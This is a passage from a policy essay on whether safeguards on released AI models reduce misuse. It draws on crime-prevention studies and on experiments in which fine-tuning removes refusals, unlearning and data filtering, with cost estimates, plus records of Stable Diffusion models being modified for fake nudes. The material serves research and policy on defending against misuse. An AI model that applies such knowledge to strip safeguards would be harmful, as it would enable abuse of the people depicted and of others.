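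These percentages are too large because they come from a statistical model of the logarithm of the theft rate, and large differences in logarithms do not equal percentage changes. After correct conversion, the 72 percent becomes about 51 percent, which is close to the raw comparison. The rise for older cars becomes about 30 percent and the net fall about 37 percent.

That is still a large effect for a device that cost no more than 50 euros per car and required no action from the driver. The paper estimates that each prevented theft cost about 1,500 euros. With the converted figure, the cost rises to about 1,900 euros, compared with estimates of about 5,000 to 12,000 euros for the social cost of a vehicle theft. *Engine Immobilizers (Australia)*, a review by the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions, also rates the device as effective in Australia, which introduced its own mandate in 2001.

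The details matter for AI because they indicate which thieves gave up. The effect of immobilisers on theft was about twice as large for the two cheapest classes of car as for the others, and for executive cars it was too small to distinguish from chance. Van Ours and Vollaard link this to police officers' impression that immobilisers mainly stopped joyriders and people who wanted a ride home after a night out. Professionals could still steal the keys or haul the car away on a truck.

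Thieves took about ten years to find a way to reprogram the car's electronics and start it without the original key. Even then, the method required preparation and technical knowledge, which kept most casual thieves out.

The estimate of displacement to older cars is imprecise, but this displacement was bound to fade as those cars were scrapped. The study did not look closely at other crimes, and notes only that motorcycle theft, the most likely substitute, was falling throughout the period.

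### Household gas and suicide

The most striking evidence about opportunity comes from suicide rather than crime. British homes once used gas that contained carbon monoxide, and many people died by suicide with it. During the 1960s and early 1970s, suppliers gradually switched to gas without carbon monoxide for commercial reasons. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they were rising in most other European countries. Domestic gas accounted for 40 percent of the deaths in 1963 and almost none by 1975.

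Rough arithmetic suggests that few people switched methods. Forty percent of 5,714 is about 2,290 gas deaths, and total suicides fell by about 2,020, so deaths by other methods rose by around 270 a year. Even if all of those people would otherwise have used gas, nearly nine in ten gas deaths were not replaced by deaths from another method. This assumes that suicides by other methods would have stayed level without the change, which nobody can check directly.

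*Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* (Kreitman and Platt, 1984) compared the same fall in suicide with unemployment. The two had usually risen together in Britain, but between 1962 and 1971 unemployment rose while suicide fell. When Kreitman and Platt excluded deaths from domestic gas, the usual relationship returned, with a correlation of 0.88 for 1955 to 1980. This makes it less likely that suicide fell simply because people had become happier.

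Scotland and the Netherlands also removed the poison from their gas, but the change seemed to have less effect on suicide there. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), concluded that suicides by other methods happened to be rising in those countries at the time and hid the benefit. They may be right, but displacement would also cause a rise in other methods, so their explanation is hard to confirm from national totals.

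Even people with a very strong motive do not always look for a substitute when the familiar means disappears, which supports the structural argument. But we cannot infer from this that a blackmailer behaves like a person in despair. The gas change was also more complete than most safeguards, because every household on the network got the new gas and nobody could keep a supply of the old.

### How often blocked crime moves elsewhere

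*The Evidence on Displacement*, published by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, describes Guerette and Bowers's review of 102 evaluations of situational measures. Many evaluations looked for displacement in several ways, which gave 572 checks in total. The reviewers found displacement in 26 percent of the checks and the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in 27 percent, where crime also fell at places or times that the measure did not cover. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare crimes prevented with crimes moved to nearby areas, and on average the measures prevented more crimes than they moved.

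CREST's later review, *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, seems less reassuring. It covers studies published up to March 2021 and finds signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 that looked for it, or 55 percent. The two reviews' figures are compatible because the first counts each check for displacement, while the second counts each study. A study with five checks and one positive result counts as one in five in the first review and as one positive study in the second. Neither figure measures how much crime moved. CREST also found diffusion of benefits in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for it, but researchers may be more likely to look for it where they expect to find it.

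*Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviewed 43 studies of areas bigger than a few street corners and concluded that displacement is uncommon. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places and found no substantial shift of crime to nearby areas. The reductions in crime were mostly modest to moderate, though, and policing strategies generally had larger effects than situational ones.

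Field studies of crime prevention provide the most evidence on whether crime moves to another place. This kind of displacement hardly matters for AI, because someone whose image model refuses a request tries another model rather than moving elsewhere. Nearly half of the checks in Guerette and Bowers's review were for crime moving to another place. Only 49, or 9 percent, were for offenders changing their methods. CREST likewise found 28 studies with displacement to another place but only a handful with a change of target or method, and says that far less is known about these.

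The reasons displacement is often limited are more useful than the averages. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, offenders are more likely to move on if they are strongly motivated, if they know the alternative well, and if it is close by. When a local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter will not cross town to steal elsewhere, but a career criminal or someone with an addiction may well do so.

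By these standards, misuse of AI is a mixed case. Teenagers who make a fake nude on a whim are casual offenders, and many would presumably stop at a small obstacle. But an alternative model is easier to reach than the next supermarket. If a friend can send a link to an unguarded model with a similar interface, switching takes little effort or new knowledge. Organised fraudsters have the motive and the time to switch. The reviews make it unreasonable to assume that all blocked misuse will move elsewhere, but they don't provide a percentage that anyone can apply to AI models.

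In one of CREST's rarer examples, smugglers began to rely on port employees after Rotterdam tightened security at its port. Employees could pass on information and access cards or get round the checks, so the new security made skilled insiders more valuable. A safeguard in a model could similarly make many users depend on the few people who know how to remove it.

### Pirated books and films

Digital piracy is a closer parallel to released models, since a pirated file can also be copied without limit. Kamachee and colleagues cite an 11 to 14 percent rise in legal sales from a 2023 memo that the economist Michael Smith wrote for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. But the memo gives "more than 14 percent", and only for electronic books in one study.

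That study is *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (Reimers, 2016). Publishers had paid a company to find illegal copies of particular titles and have links to them removed. Reimers compared the change in sales of protected titles with the change for other titles. She found that most of the gain came from stopping casual infringement rather than professional piracy. An earlier review had reported the effect as 11 percent, so the range probably reflects two versions of one result.

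A randomised experiment supports the same mechanism. In *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?* (2019), Sivan, Smith and Telang gave 235 people $20 each and asked them to find a film they wanted, using a search engine the researchers had built. With ordinary results, 80 percent got the film legally, compared with 94 percent when legal links were at the top and 56 percent when the engine promoted pirate links. Even people whose first search suggested that they wanted a pirated copy were more likely to pay when legal links came first. Because the participants had been given money and knew they were in a study, the differences between the groups are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

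Neither study shows what happens if one developer adds a safeguard and its rivals don't. Britain's blocking of pirate websites is a better guide to that. In 2012, courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, then one of the largest sources of pirated files. Smith and three colleagues found that its users mostly moved to other pirate sites, and that legal viewing did not rise. In November 2013, the courts ordered blocks on many sites almost at once, including 19 that offered video. Former users of those sites then increased their visits to paid streaming services by 12 percent on average, according to *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*. The increase was 3.5 percent among the lightest users of the blocked sites and 23.6 percent among the heaviest, as one would expect if the blocks caused it.

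In field studies of crime prevention, a barrier on a single source achieved little while equally good sources were easy to find, but barriers on many sources worked even though determined users could still get round them. These findings are good evidence for a rule that covers all developers of similar models, rather than one that puts the whole duty on a single developer.

One important difference in incentives is that a blocked film pirate could get much the same film on Netflix, while no legal service offers what a person making sexual images of a classmate wants. That person may therefore be more tempted to keep looking, but he may also be more easily frightened off, because what he is doing is worse.

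### How car makers came to fit immobilisers

Immobilisers had been on the market since about 1990, so manufacturers did not lack the technology. Van Ours and Vollaard point out that car theft is rare. In 1995, thieves took about one Dutch car in 200, and people tend to take too few precautions against rare losses. If buyers don't ask for security, a manufacturer has little reason to spend money on it.

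The British government first tried to improve car security through publicity. In 1992 the Home Office began publishing a Car Theft Index, which ranked models by how often they were stolen, so that buyers and insurers could see which manufacturers' cars were easiest to steal. Security improved in the following years, but insurers were pressing for the same changes and the European mandate was coming, so it is hard to say how much the index contributed.

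The mandate had a much clearer effect on what manufacturers did. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998, and many manufacturers acted before the deadline. In the United States, which had no mandate, about a third of cars on the road had the device by 2010, compared with almost 90 percent in the Netherlands.

Most manufacturers in the American market eventually made immobilisers standard, but Hyundai and Kia lagged far behind. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by insurers, found that immobilisers were standard on only 26 percent of the two companies' 2015 models, compared with 96 percent for other manufacturers. Both companies fitted immobilisers in Canada, where the law required them.

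Thieves in Milwaukee discovered that they could start the unprotected cars in moments with common household tools, and thefts there rose sharply in 2021. By the summer of 2022, videos on TikTok and YouTube had spread the method among teenagers across the country. In February 2023 the federal road safety agency linked the trend to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

That month the companies began to offer a free software update for about eight million cars. The Highway Loss Data Institute later found that theft claims were roughly half as frequent for updated cars as for similar cars without the update. That is a good result for a repair made years after the sale. But owners had to bring their cars in for the update, and many were slow to do so. Thieves also often broke a car's window before learning that it had the update.

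Seattle, Cleveland, New York and other cities sued Hyundai and Kia. They argued that the companies had saved money by omitting a common safeguard and had left the public to pay for the police work and the crashes. The companies blamed the thieves and the videos. In November 2023 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the cities' main claims but did not decide who was at fault. In a separate settlement with 35 state attorneys general in December 2025, the companies agreed to fit immobilisers in all future cars for the American market and to offer free hardware repairs for cars already on the road.

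The Kia and Hyundai thefts, unlike the crimes in the Dutch study, resemble misuse of released models in that once someone had found the weakness, instructions spread to thousands of people with almost no effort. But each thief still had to go out at night and break into a car, and could be caught doing it.

Market pressure is also likely to do less to make models safer than it did to make cars more secure. Car buyers risk losing an easily stolen car, but people who download an unguarded image model seldom become its victims, so they have little reason to prefer a safer one. This strengthens the case for a mandate, provided there is a safeguard worth requiring.

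### Counting the harms prevented

The studies point to two quantities that determine how much good a precaution does: the share of attempts it blocks, and the share of blocked people who succeed some other way. In the simplest case:

harms prevented = attempts × share blocked × (1 − share displaced)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people a year try to make a fake nude with a certain image model, and a safeguard blocks 60 percent of them. If 30 percent of those 6,000 people switch to another tool and succeed, the safeguard prevents 4,200 harms. A safeguard that blocks 90 percent would prevent only 900 harms if an equally good unguarded model were so easy to get that 90 percent of the blocked people switched to it and succeeded.

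The formula counts a displaced harm as equal to the original, although a clumsier tool may produce a less convincing picture. It also leaves out people who never try because they have heard that the model no longer works.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats the share blocked as fixed, which stops being true once someone modifies the model and publishes a copy without the safeguard.

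Suppose the altered copy appears one month after release, and 90 percent of the people who would otherwise have given up then find it and use it. In the first month the safeguard prevents 350 harms, a twelfth of 4,200. Over the other eleven months it prevents 385, a tenth of the 3,850 it would have prevented without the copy. The total for the year drops from 4,200 to 735. In the second year, when the copy is available from the start, the total is 420.

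More generally, the first year's total must be multiplied by *t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *f*), where *t* is the fraction of the year before the altered copy appears and *f* is the share of people who find and use it. The total would rise to 2,310 if removing the safeguard took six months instead of one. It would rise to 2,275 if the copy still appeared after one month but hosting sites made it hard enough to find that only half of the people found and used it. With these invented numbers, five more months of tamper resistance help about as much as making the copy that hard to find.

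Hosting sites may struggle to keep banned models unavailable. In May 2025, CivitAI banned models made to imitate real people. Kamachee and colleagues report that users organised to save more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. The ban may still have reduced the number of people who found the models.

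A car immobiliser has to stop the ordinary thief, whereas a safeguard on a released model has to stop the ablest person willing to publish an altered version. Suppose 100 people each have a 1 percent chance of removing the safeguard and sharing the altered model. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. With 500 such people, it is over 99 percent. A safeguard could therefore stop nearly everyone who attacks it and still fail, because the public can use the altered model once one person shares it.

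None of the field studies measured anything like this. The Dutch thieves who learned to reprogram a car's electronics could share the method, but not copies of a reprogrammed car. The old gas used in British homes could not be copied and distributed either. The piracy studies do involve unlimited copying, but the blocks and removed links targeted access to the files without changing them, so these studies are better evidence about hosting sites and search engines than about safeguards in the weights. Comparisons between image models trained with and without sexual images bear more directly on such safeguards.

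Cars also differ from released models in who holds the product. The owner of a Kia wants the thief to fail and has a reason to install the update. A person who intends to misuse a model holds the copy himself and will not install an update that stops him. This makes the immobiliser a better precedent for precautions before release than for repairs afterwards. The gas change is closer in this respect, because it worked on people who had the dangerous product in their own homes. It worked by changing what the supplier delivered, but it depended on the old supply running out.

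The supply of unprotected cars also runs out, though more slowly. Van Ours and Vollaard expected displacement to shrink as owners scrapped cars without immobilisers, which takes about 25 years for nearly a whole fleet. Downloaded models don't wear out, so an unguarded model from this year will work just as well in ten years, on cheaper computers. It may lose users as better models appear, but only if the newer models are also better for misuse. If careful developers make them worse for misuse, some people will have a reason to keep using the old one.

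## Experiments on safeguards that must survive modification

A safeguard on a released model works only if it still hinders misuse after a stranger has copied the weights, fine-tuned them and perhaps published the result. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning the model themselves and checking whether the safeguard still works.

### Refusals and the knowledge behind them

Users can leave out separate filter programs, but refusal training changes the model's weights. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it refuses similar requests too. The model learns most of what it knows earlier, in pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text, and refusal training leaves that knowledge largely intact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper"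 around abilities that remain.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, measured how easily tampering removes a model's safeguards. They subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (full and convincing help). They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a badly damaged model is of little use to a criminal. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their most effective attacks. Most had eight billion weights or fewer, but in early tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were no more resistant.

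Refusals still stop people who use the unmodified model, a group that may include most casual offenders. They do little to stop someone who modifies the model, and nothing to stop someone who downloads the modified copy.

### Attempts to make a finished model forget

Researchers were working on deeper safeguards well before 2025. Unlearning is meant to remove a body of knowledge from a finished model, while tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent later fine-tuning from restoring harmful behaviour. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, the best-known method of tamper-resistant training, and presented it as the first to withstand rigorous attacks by its own inventors.

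TAR held up much less well in other teams' tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left it out of its comparisons partly because two other teams had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Hossain and colleagues later tested a TAR version of Meta's Llama 3. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but even before any tampering, the model scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test, compared with 0.45 without TAR. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, and the rest from answers in the wrong format.

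Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who noticed that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers report that the best defences resist only several hundred. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. An honest inventor can still overestimate a defence, because after a year of work they have probably fixed every weakness they could think of, so the defence survives the attacks they try.

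Some defences work against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues weakened an attack and tuned a defence called Booster against it, Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. None of the defences withstood the full-strength attacks, which matter more because one person who succeeds can share the modified model.

### Never teaching the model in the first place

If developers cannot reliably make a model forget something, they can try leaving it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* is the fullest public test of this idea. O'Brien and colleagues from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the British government's AI Security Institute and other institutions tried to keep language models ignorant of biology relevant to biological weapons. They measured the models' ignorance with questions on related but fairly harmless knowledge.

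They used a language model to compile a list of telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents. Their strict filter discarded any training document that contained two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4 percent of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4 percent from a shorter final stage. A milder version used a second program in the final stage to keep flagged documents that appeared harmless, and it discarded about 5 percent of the documents in that stage. The second program required less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model.

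The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed in what the filter had removed, so comparing them isolates the effect of the missing documents much better than comparing two companies' products would. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

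The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version of the test, in which models could not compare the options. The filter also helped on multiple choice, though less than circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts how a model processes a harmful topic.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge. The researchers saw no loss on tests of common sense, reading, or general knowledge outside biology. They caution that discarding so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

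They also trained models on false biology. This did not improve on filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous topics, perhaps because even wrong biology made the models better at guessing.

The main weakness of filtering was that models could still use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information together.

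O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a web search can find the passage, the user could read it without the model. That is a reasonable answer for a single fact in one abstract, but it is less convincing for a model that can search hundreds of papers, combine what it finds and explain it to someone who would not have understood any of them. Filtering removes knowledge from a model, but a capable model is dangerous partly because of what it can do with text it has just read.

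### What it costs to put the knowledge back

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a fine-tuning run of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in computer time, and that someone could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for under $100. The original filtering took a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, or about $11,500 at the hourly rate of $4 per chip that they assume. Filtering therefore costs the developer far more than the computing needed to undo it, though still very little compared with training a leading model.

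Their estimate assumes that the modifier already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands, so they hope the difficulty of getting data will be the barrier instead. The documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to assemble. They think a modifier might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to collect something comparable, and that truly dangerous material would be even harder to get.

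If they are right, a filter's resistance to tampering depends mostly on how scarce the missing material is. In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues trained models that predict the properties of proteins, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and barely changed their performance on others, and the effect grew with the size of the model. But the missing sequences are not scarce, since most are in public databases. Restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 even for the largest model, which had three billion weights.

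Other tests from 2026 used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data rather than whole documents, since a news story about farming may contain two useful sentences about infection. Their filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. The filtered model scored close to chance on medical exams, slightly worse than normal on biology, and normally on other subjects. Removing whole documents was less effective, with the resulting model predicting medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computing power.

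The factor of 7,000 measures how ignorant the model was at the start, though, not how long it stayed ignorant. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, filtering individual words took about 13 times as many tokens to undo as unlearning did, while filtering whole documents took only 1.5 times as many. That last advantage is much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents.

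Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found document filtering weaker still. In a model with one billion weights, about 100,000 tokens of medical text were enough to undo it. They then combined filtering with regular adjustments to the weights during pretraining, which made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. Undoing the combination took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many, and the model's general performance barely suffered. The advantage over filtering alone was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may grow further in larger ones. Even so, 2.1 million tokens is about 0.01 percent of what the model had seen in training.

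One filter failed after 100,000 tokens and another withstood 300 million, probably because the tests measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a safeguard as undone once the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. A model may do this largely by learning the papers' vocabulary and style, and a small unfiltered model knows little medicine to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues asked specialised questions that a model cannot answer from style alone. Their test seems closer to measuring what a criminal would need, but the gap between the results is a good reason not to quote "300 million tokens" as a general property of filtering.

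It is also unclear how durable filtering would be in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to undo a filter. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and nobody should be confident about which trend would hold at that scale.

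### Where filtering fits the misuse

Casper and colleagues conclude from studies up to 2025 that filtering training data builds fairly durable safeguards when it removes a whole scientific or technical field, but not when it targets a tendency such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can remove most of their sources. By contrast, a model can be rude without special knowledge, and it may even need examples of rudeness to learn what to avoid. Filtering therefore seems as poorly suited to preventing fraud as refusals are.

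The experiments above tested text and protein models, so they apply to image and video generators only by analogy. A generator has to learn what naked bodies look like from pictures, so the ability to depict nudity is more like knowledge than a tendency. A developer can leave those pictures out of the training data, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the unmodified model should then be much worse at depicting nudity. But someone modifying the model can replace the pictures without expert help, because pornography is abundant online. The main obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues count on is therefore missing. The modifier still needs computing power and some skill, and video probably takes more of both.

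The open-book weakness has a counterpart in fake nudes. The user supplies the victim's face, which no filter on the training data could have removed, so the developer can withhold only the general ability to draw the body. That may well be enough to stop an ordinary teenager using the released version.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

A developer that cannot build a lasting safeguard can still test what someone could gain by modifying its model. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found little public evidence that leading developers of open-weight models rigorously tested them with the safeguards removed. Testing only the version with refusals intact reveals little about what a modified model could do.

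OpenAI published a much better test the following month, when it released gpt-oss-120b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined a skilled adversary who had millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make private copies of the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They then compared these copies with rival open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

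The altered model almost entirely stopped refusing requests, without losing general ability. In biology, it improved substantially but beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four tests, by one point. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1. In hacking, the extra training barely helped, and the model could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach the High threshold in either field.

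This is a sound way to measure risk before a release, whether or not a law requires it, because it tests what the developer is giving away. However, it estimates the maximum danger only for the methods available at the time, and someone modifying the same weights in 2027 will have better ones. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and that further training on the documents they had filtered out might have raised the scores. They also did not give the rival models the same extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

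In the test, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, which it had not done for o4-mini. Perhaps the remaining half was enough to teach the model nearly everything in the full datasets. O'Brien and colleagues discarded every document their list caught, which may explain much of the difference in results. So a developer that says it filtered the data has not answered much unless it can also say how much it removed and what the model could still do afterwards.

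### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the partial safeguard

Hacking is a harder case than biology because the useful and harmful skills overlap so much. When the American and British governments tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack computer systems, according to results published by the American standards agency NIST. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

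Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability itself by removing cyberattack material from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent, so the removal reduced the increase between the two models by about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48.

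The doubling of the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, matters more in a long attack because failures add up. If an attack needed five steps in a row and the model succeeded at each at the rate measured in the test, its chance of completing all five would fall from 61 to 35 percent. That reduction would be worthwhile, but real attackers can often retry a failed step. At Kimi K3's rate, the chance would have been 0.4 percent.

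The reduction may also not survive modification. K3.1 Pro shares its base with Kimi K3, as Maier notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), so Moonshot presumably removed the material only from the later training, and the base kept what it had learned in pretraining. The filtering that held up in *Deep Ignorance* was applied to the pretraining data itself. The 81 percent is the score of the model as released, and someone who trains it further on suitable data might recover much of the difference.

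Moonshot probably could not have got close to 33 percent by removing attack material alone. Customers want models that are better at reading code, running programs and correcting their own mistakes, and those skills also make a model better at breaking into computers, even if its training data included no attacks.

Because the reduction was so partial, whether Moonshot met its duty depends on how the duty is defined. If developers must only take some precaution, Moonshot met the duty, but so would a company that removed a single document. If they must remove the dangerous ability, no developer of a strong coding model can comply, and the duty amounts to a ban on releasing such models. Neither definition seems right. A sensible duty would require developers to take the precautions whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks, and then to release the model only if the remaining ability is acceptable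 to publish. Moonshot deserves credit on the first requirement, since it gave up some performance that it could have advertised. On the second, releasing a model that scores 81 percent may be fine if people can already download models that are equally good at hacking, and reckless if they can't. The 9.5-point reduction is a minor consideration in either case.

A newer technique might make the choice less stark. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train a model so that knowledge of a sensitive field collects in a separate module that the developer can remove. In experiments that included cybersecurity and virology, removing a module disabled the targeted ability, preserved the rest, and resisted fine-tuning better than unlearning did. A developer could publish the weights without the hacking module and offer the complete model to vetted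 defenders on its own servers. This would answer much of the complaint that safeguards hinder the people who protect networks, but only if the module captures the skill as well as the facts. General coding ability may not stay confined to the module.

The table compares the main safeguards using the evidence so far. The costs and losses are rough judgements because few studies measured them the same way.

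| Safeguard | Added effort for a modifier | Cost to the developer | Loss of useful ability | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filter programs | None | Low | Some wrongly blocked requests | Strong: the user can simply leave them out |
| Refusal training | Very little | Low | Usually small | Strong: it failed in all 21 models in one study |
| Unlearning after training | Little | Low to moderate | Small to moderate | Strong: several teams undid it quickly |
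| Tamper-resistant training (TAR) | Little against a determined modifier | Moderate to high | Large in the best-known test | Fairly strong: outside teams agree on its weakness |
| Thorough filtering before pretraining | Under $100 of computing, plus the cost of finding the missing data | Under 1 percent of training computing in one study, but the developer must plan it early | None seen in unrelated fields, some in neighbouring ones | Moderate: several teams, but small models and conflicting measures of durability |
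| Filtering plus suppression during pretraining | 3 to 20 times the fine-tuning that filtering alone requires | Somewhat more than filtering | Small overall, larger in neighbouring fields | Weak: one study, up to one billion weights |
| Removable modules | More than unlearning | A change to the whole of pretraining | Small in early tests | Weak: one study |

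## Observed modification and misuse of released models

The structural argument depends not only on what experiments show a modifier could do to a model, but also on what people actually do once the weights are public. If the same misuse has followed one release after another, the next developer can hardly claim it was unforeseeable. If misuse is equally common whatever a developer does beforehand, there is little point in requiring precautions. The public record offers much better evidence on whether misuse is foreseeable than on whether precautions reduce it.

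### Stable Diffusion before and after filtering

OpenAI began the period of realistic AI images in April 2022 with DALL-E 2, which it ran only on its own computers. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the company filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, screened the generated images and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got the model to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

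That August, Stability AI published the weights of its own image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.0. The company had run a trial with users, attached a licence and supplied a filter that blocked sexual images, but anyone running the model at home could switch the filter off. The training data contained a good deal of pornography and came from LAION-5B, the web collection in which researchers later found child abuse material. Stability AI did not report checking before release whether people could use the model to make fake nudes.

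At first, people mostly made sexual images of celebrities. Then in September 2022 a technique called DreamBooth let users teach the model a new face from three to five photographs, so anyone with a few pictures online became a possible victim. Stability AI could not have known about DreamBooth in August. But even as the first developer to release such a model, it could have foreseen the misuse, because AI tools for making fake nudes had been spreading since 2017 and the freedom to fine-tune was part of what the company was offering.

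Stability AI released version 2.0 in November 2022, having trained it on part of the same collection after filtering out adult content. One Reddit post that Kamachee and colleagues quote described the model as "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content" ("not safe for work", meaning sexual material).

The paper then compared the two versions on CivitAI. Searches for three explicit words returned more than 179,345 images for version 1 and its descendants, and 128 for version 2. The first figure is a minimum because the site stops counting at 100,000 results per search. Of the models on CivitAI that modifiers had specialised for sexual content, 37,075 were built on version 1 and 186 on version 2.

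These counts greatly overstate the filter's effect. For every ordinary model built on version 1 there were 0.49 sexual ones, compared with 0.20 for version 2. Those ratios imply that modifiers had built roughly 75,700 ordinary models on version 1 and 930 on version 2, a factor of about 80. Most of the 199-fold gap in sexual models therefore exists because few people built anything on version 2. The remaining factor of about two and a half is the difference between the two ratios. Sexual models made up a third of everything built on version 1 and a sixth of everything built on version 2.

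The filter may also account for some of the 80-fold gap, since people who wanted nudity had a reason to avoid version 2. But users complained that version 2 was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, and nobody can say how many left for each reason.

The users who stayed with version 1 are an example of displacement. A woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her is no better off if he uses version 1 instead of version 2. The 128 images therefore show how little version 2 contributed to the problem, but not how many images the filter prevented, which could be close to zero.

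The comparison is also weak evidence about tamper resistance. Three years after the release, modifiers had put very little sexual content back into version 2, although pornography to train it on is easy to find. They had no reason to do so because they could easily download version 1 instead.

To judge what Stability AI should have done, we would want to know what would have happened if it had filtered the August version. I can't reliably estimate how much difference filtering would have made, but the direction of the effect seems fairly clear.

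Users would have had no unfiltered predecessor to go back to, so the filter would probably have prevented more misuse. People would also have tried much harder to undo it.

### Models that imitate real people

People have also published modified versions of released models for imitating identifiable individuals. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on CivitAI that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four in five were adapters, small files of extra weights that a user loads alongside the original model. Some makers needed only about 20 photographs, and one tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

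The "celebrities" imitated included someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer model. Of these, 2,083 imitated a real person, and 96 percent of those people were women.

Not all of these models were for making sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 percent of the celebrity models "sexy", but well under 1 percent "nude" or "nsfw". CivitAI prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had good reason to hide what a model was for. The share intended for sexual images is probably a lot higher than the explicit tags suggest, but we can't estimate how much higher from the tags.

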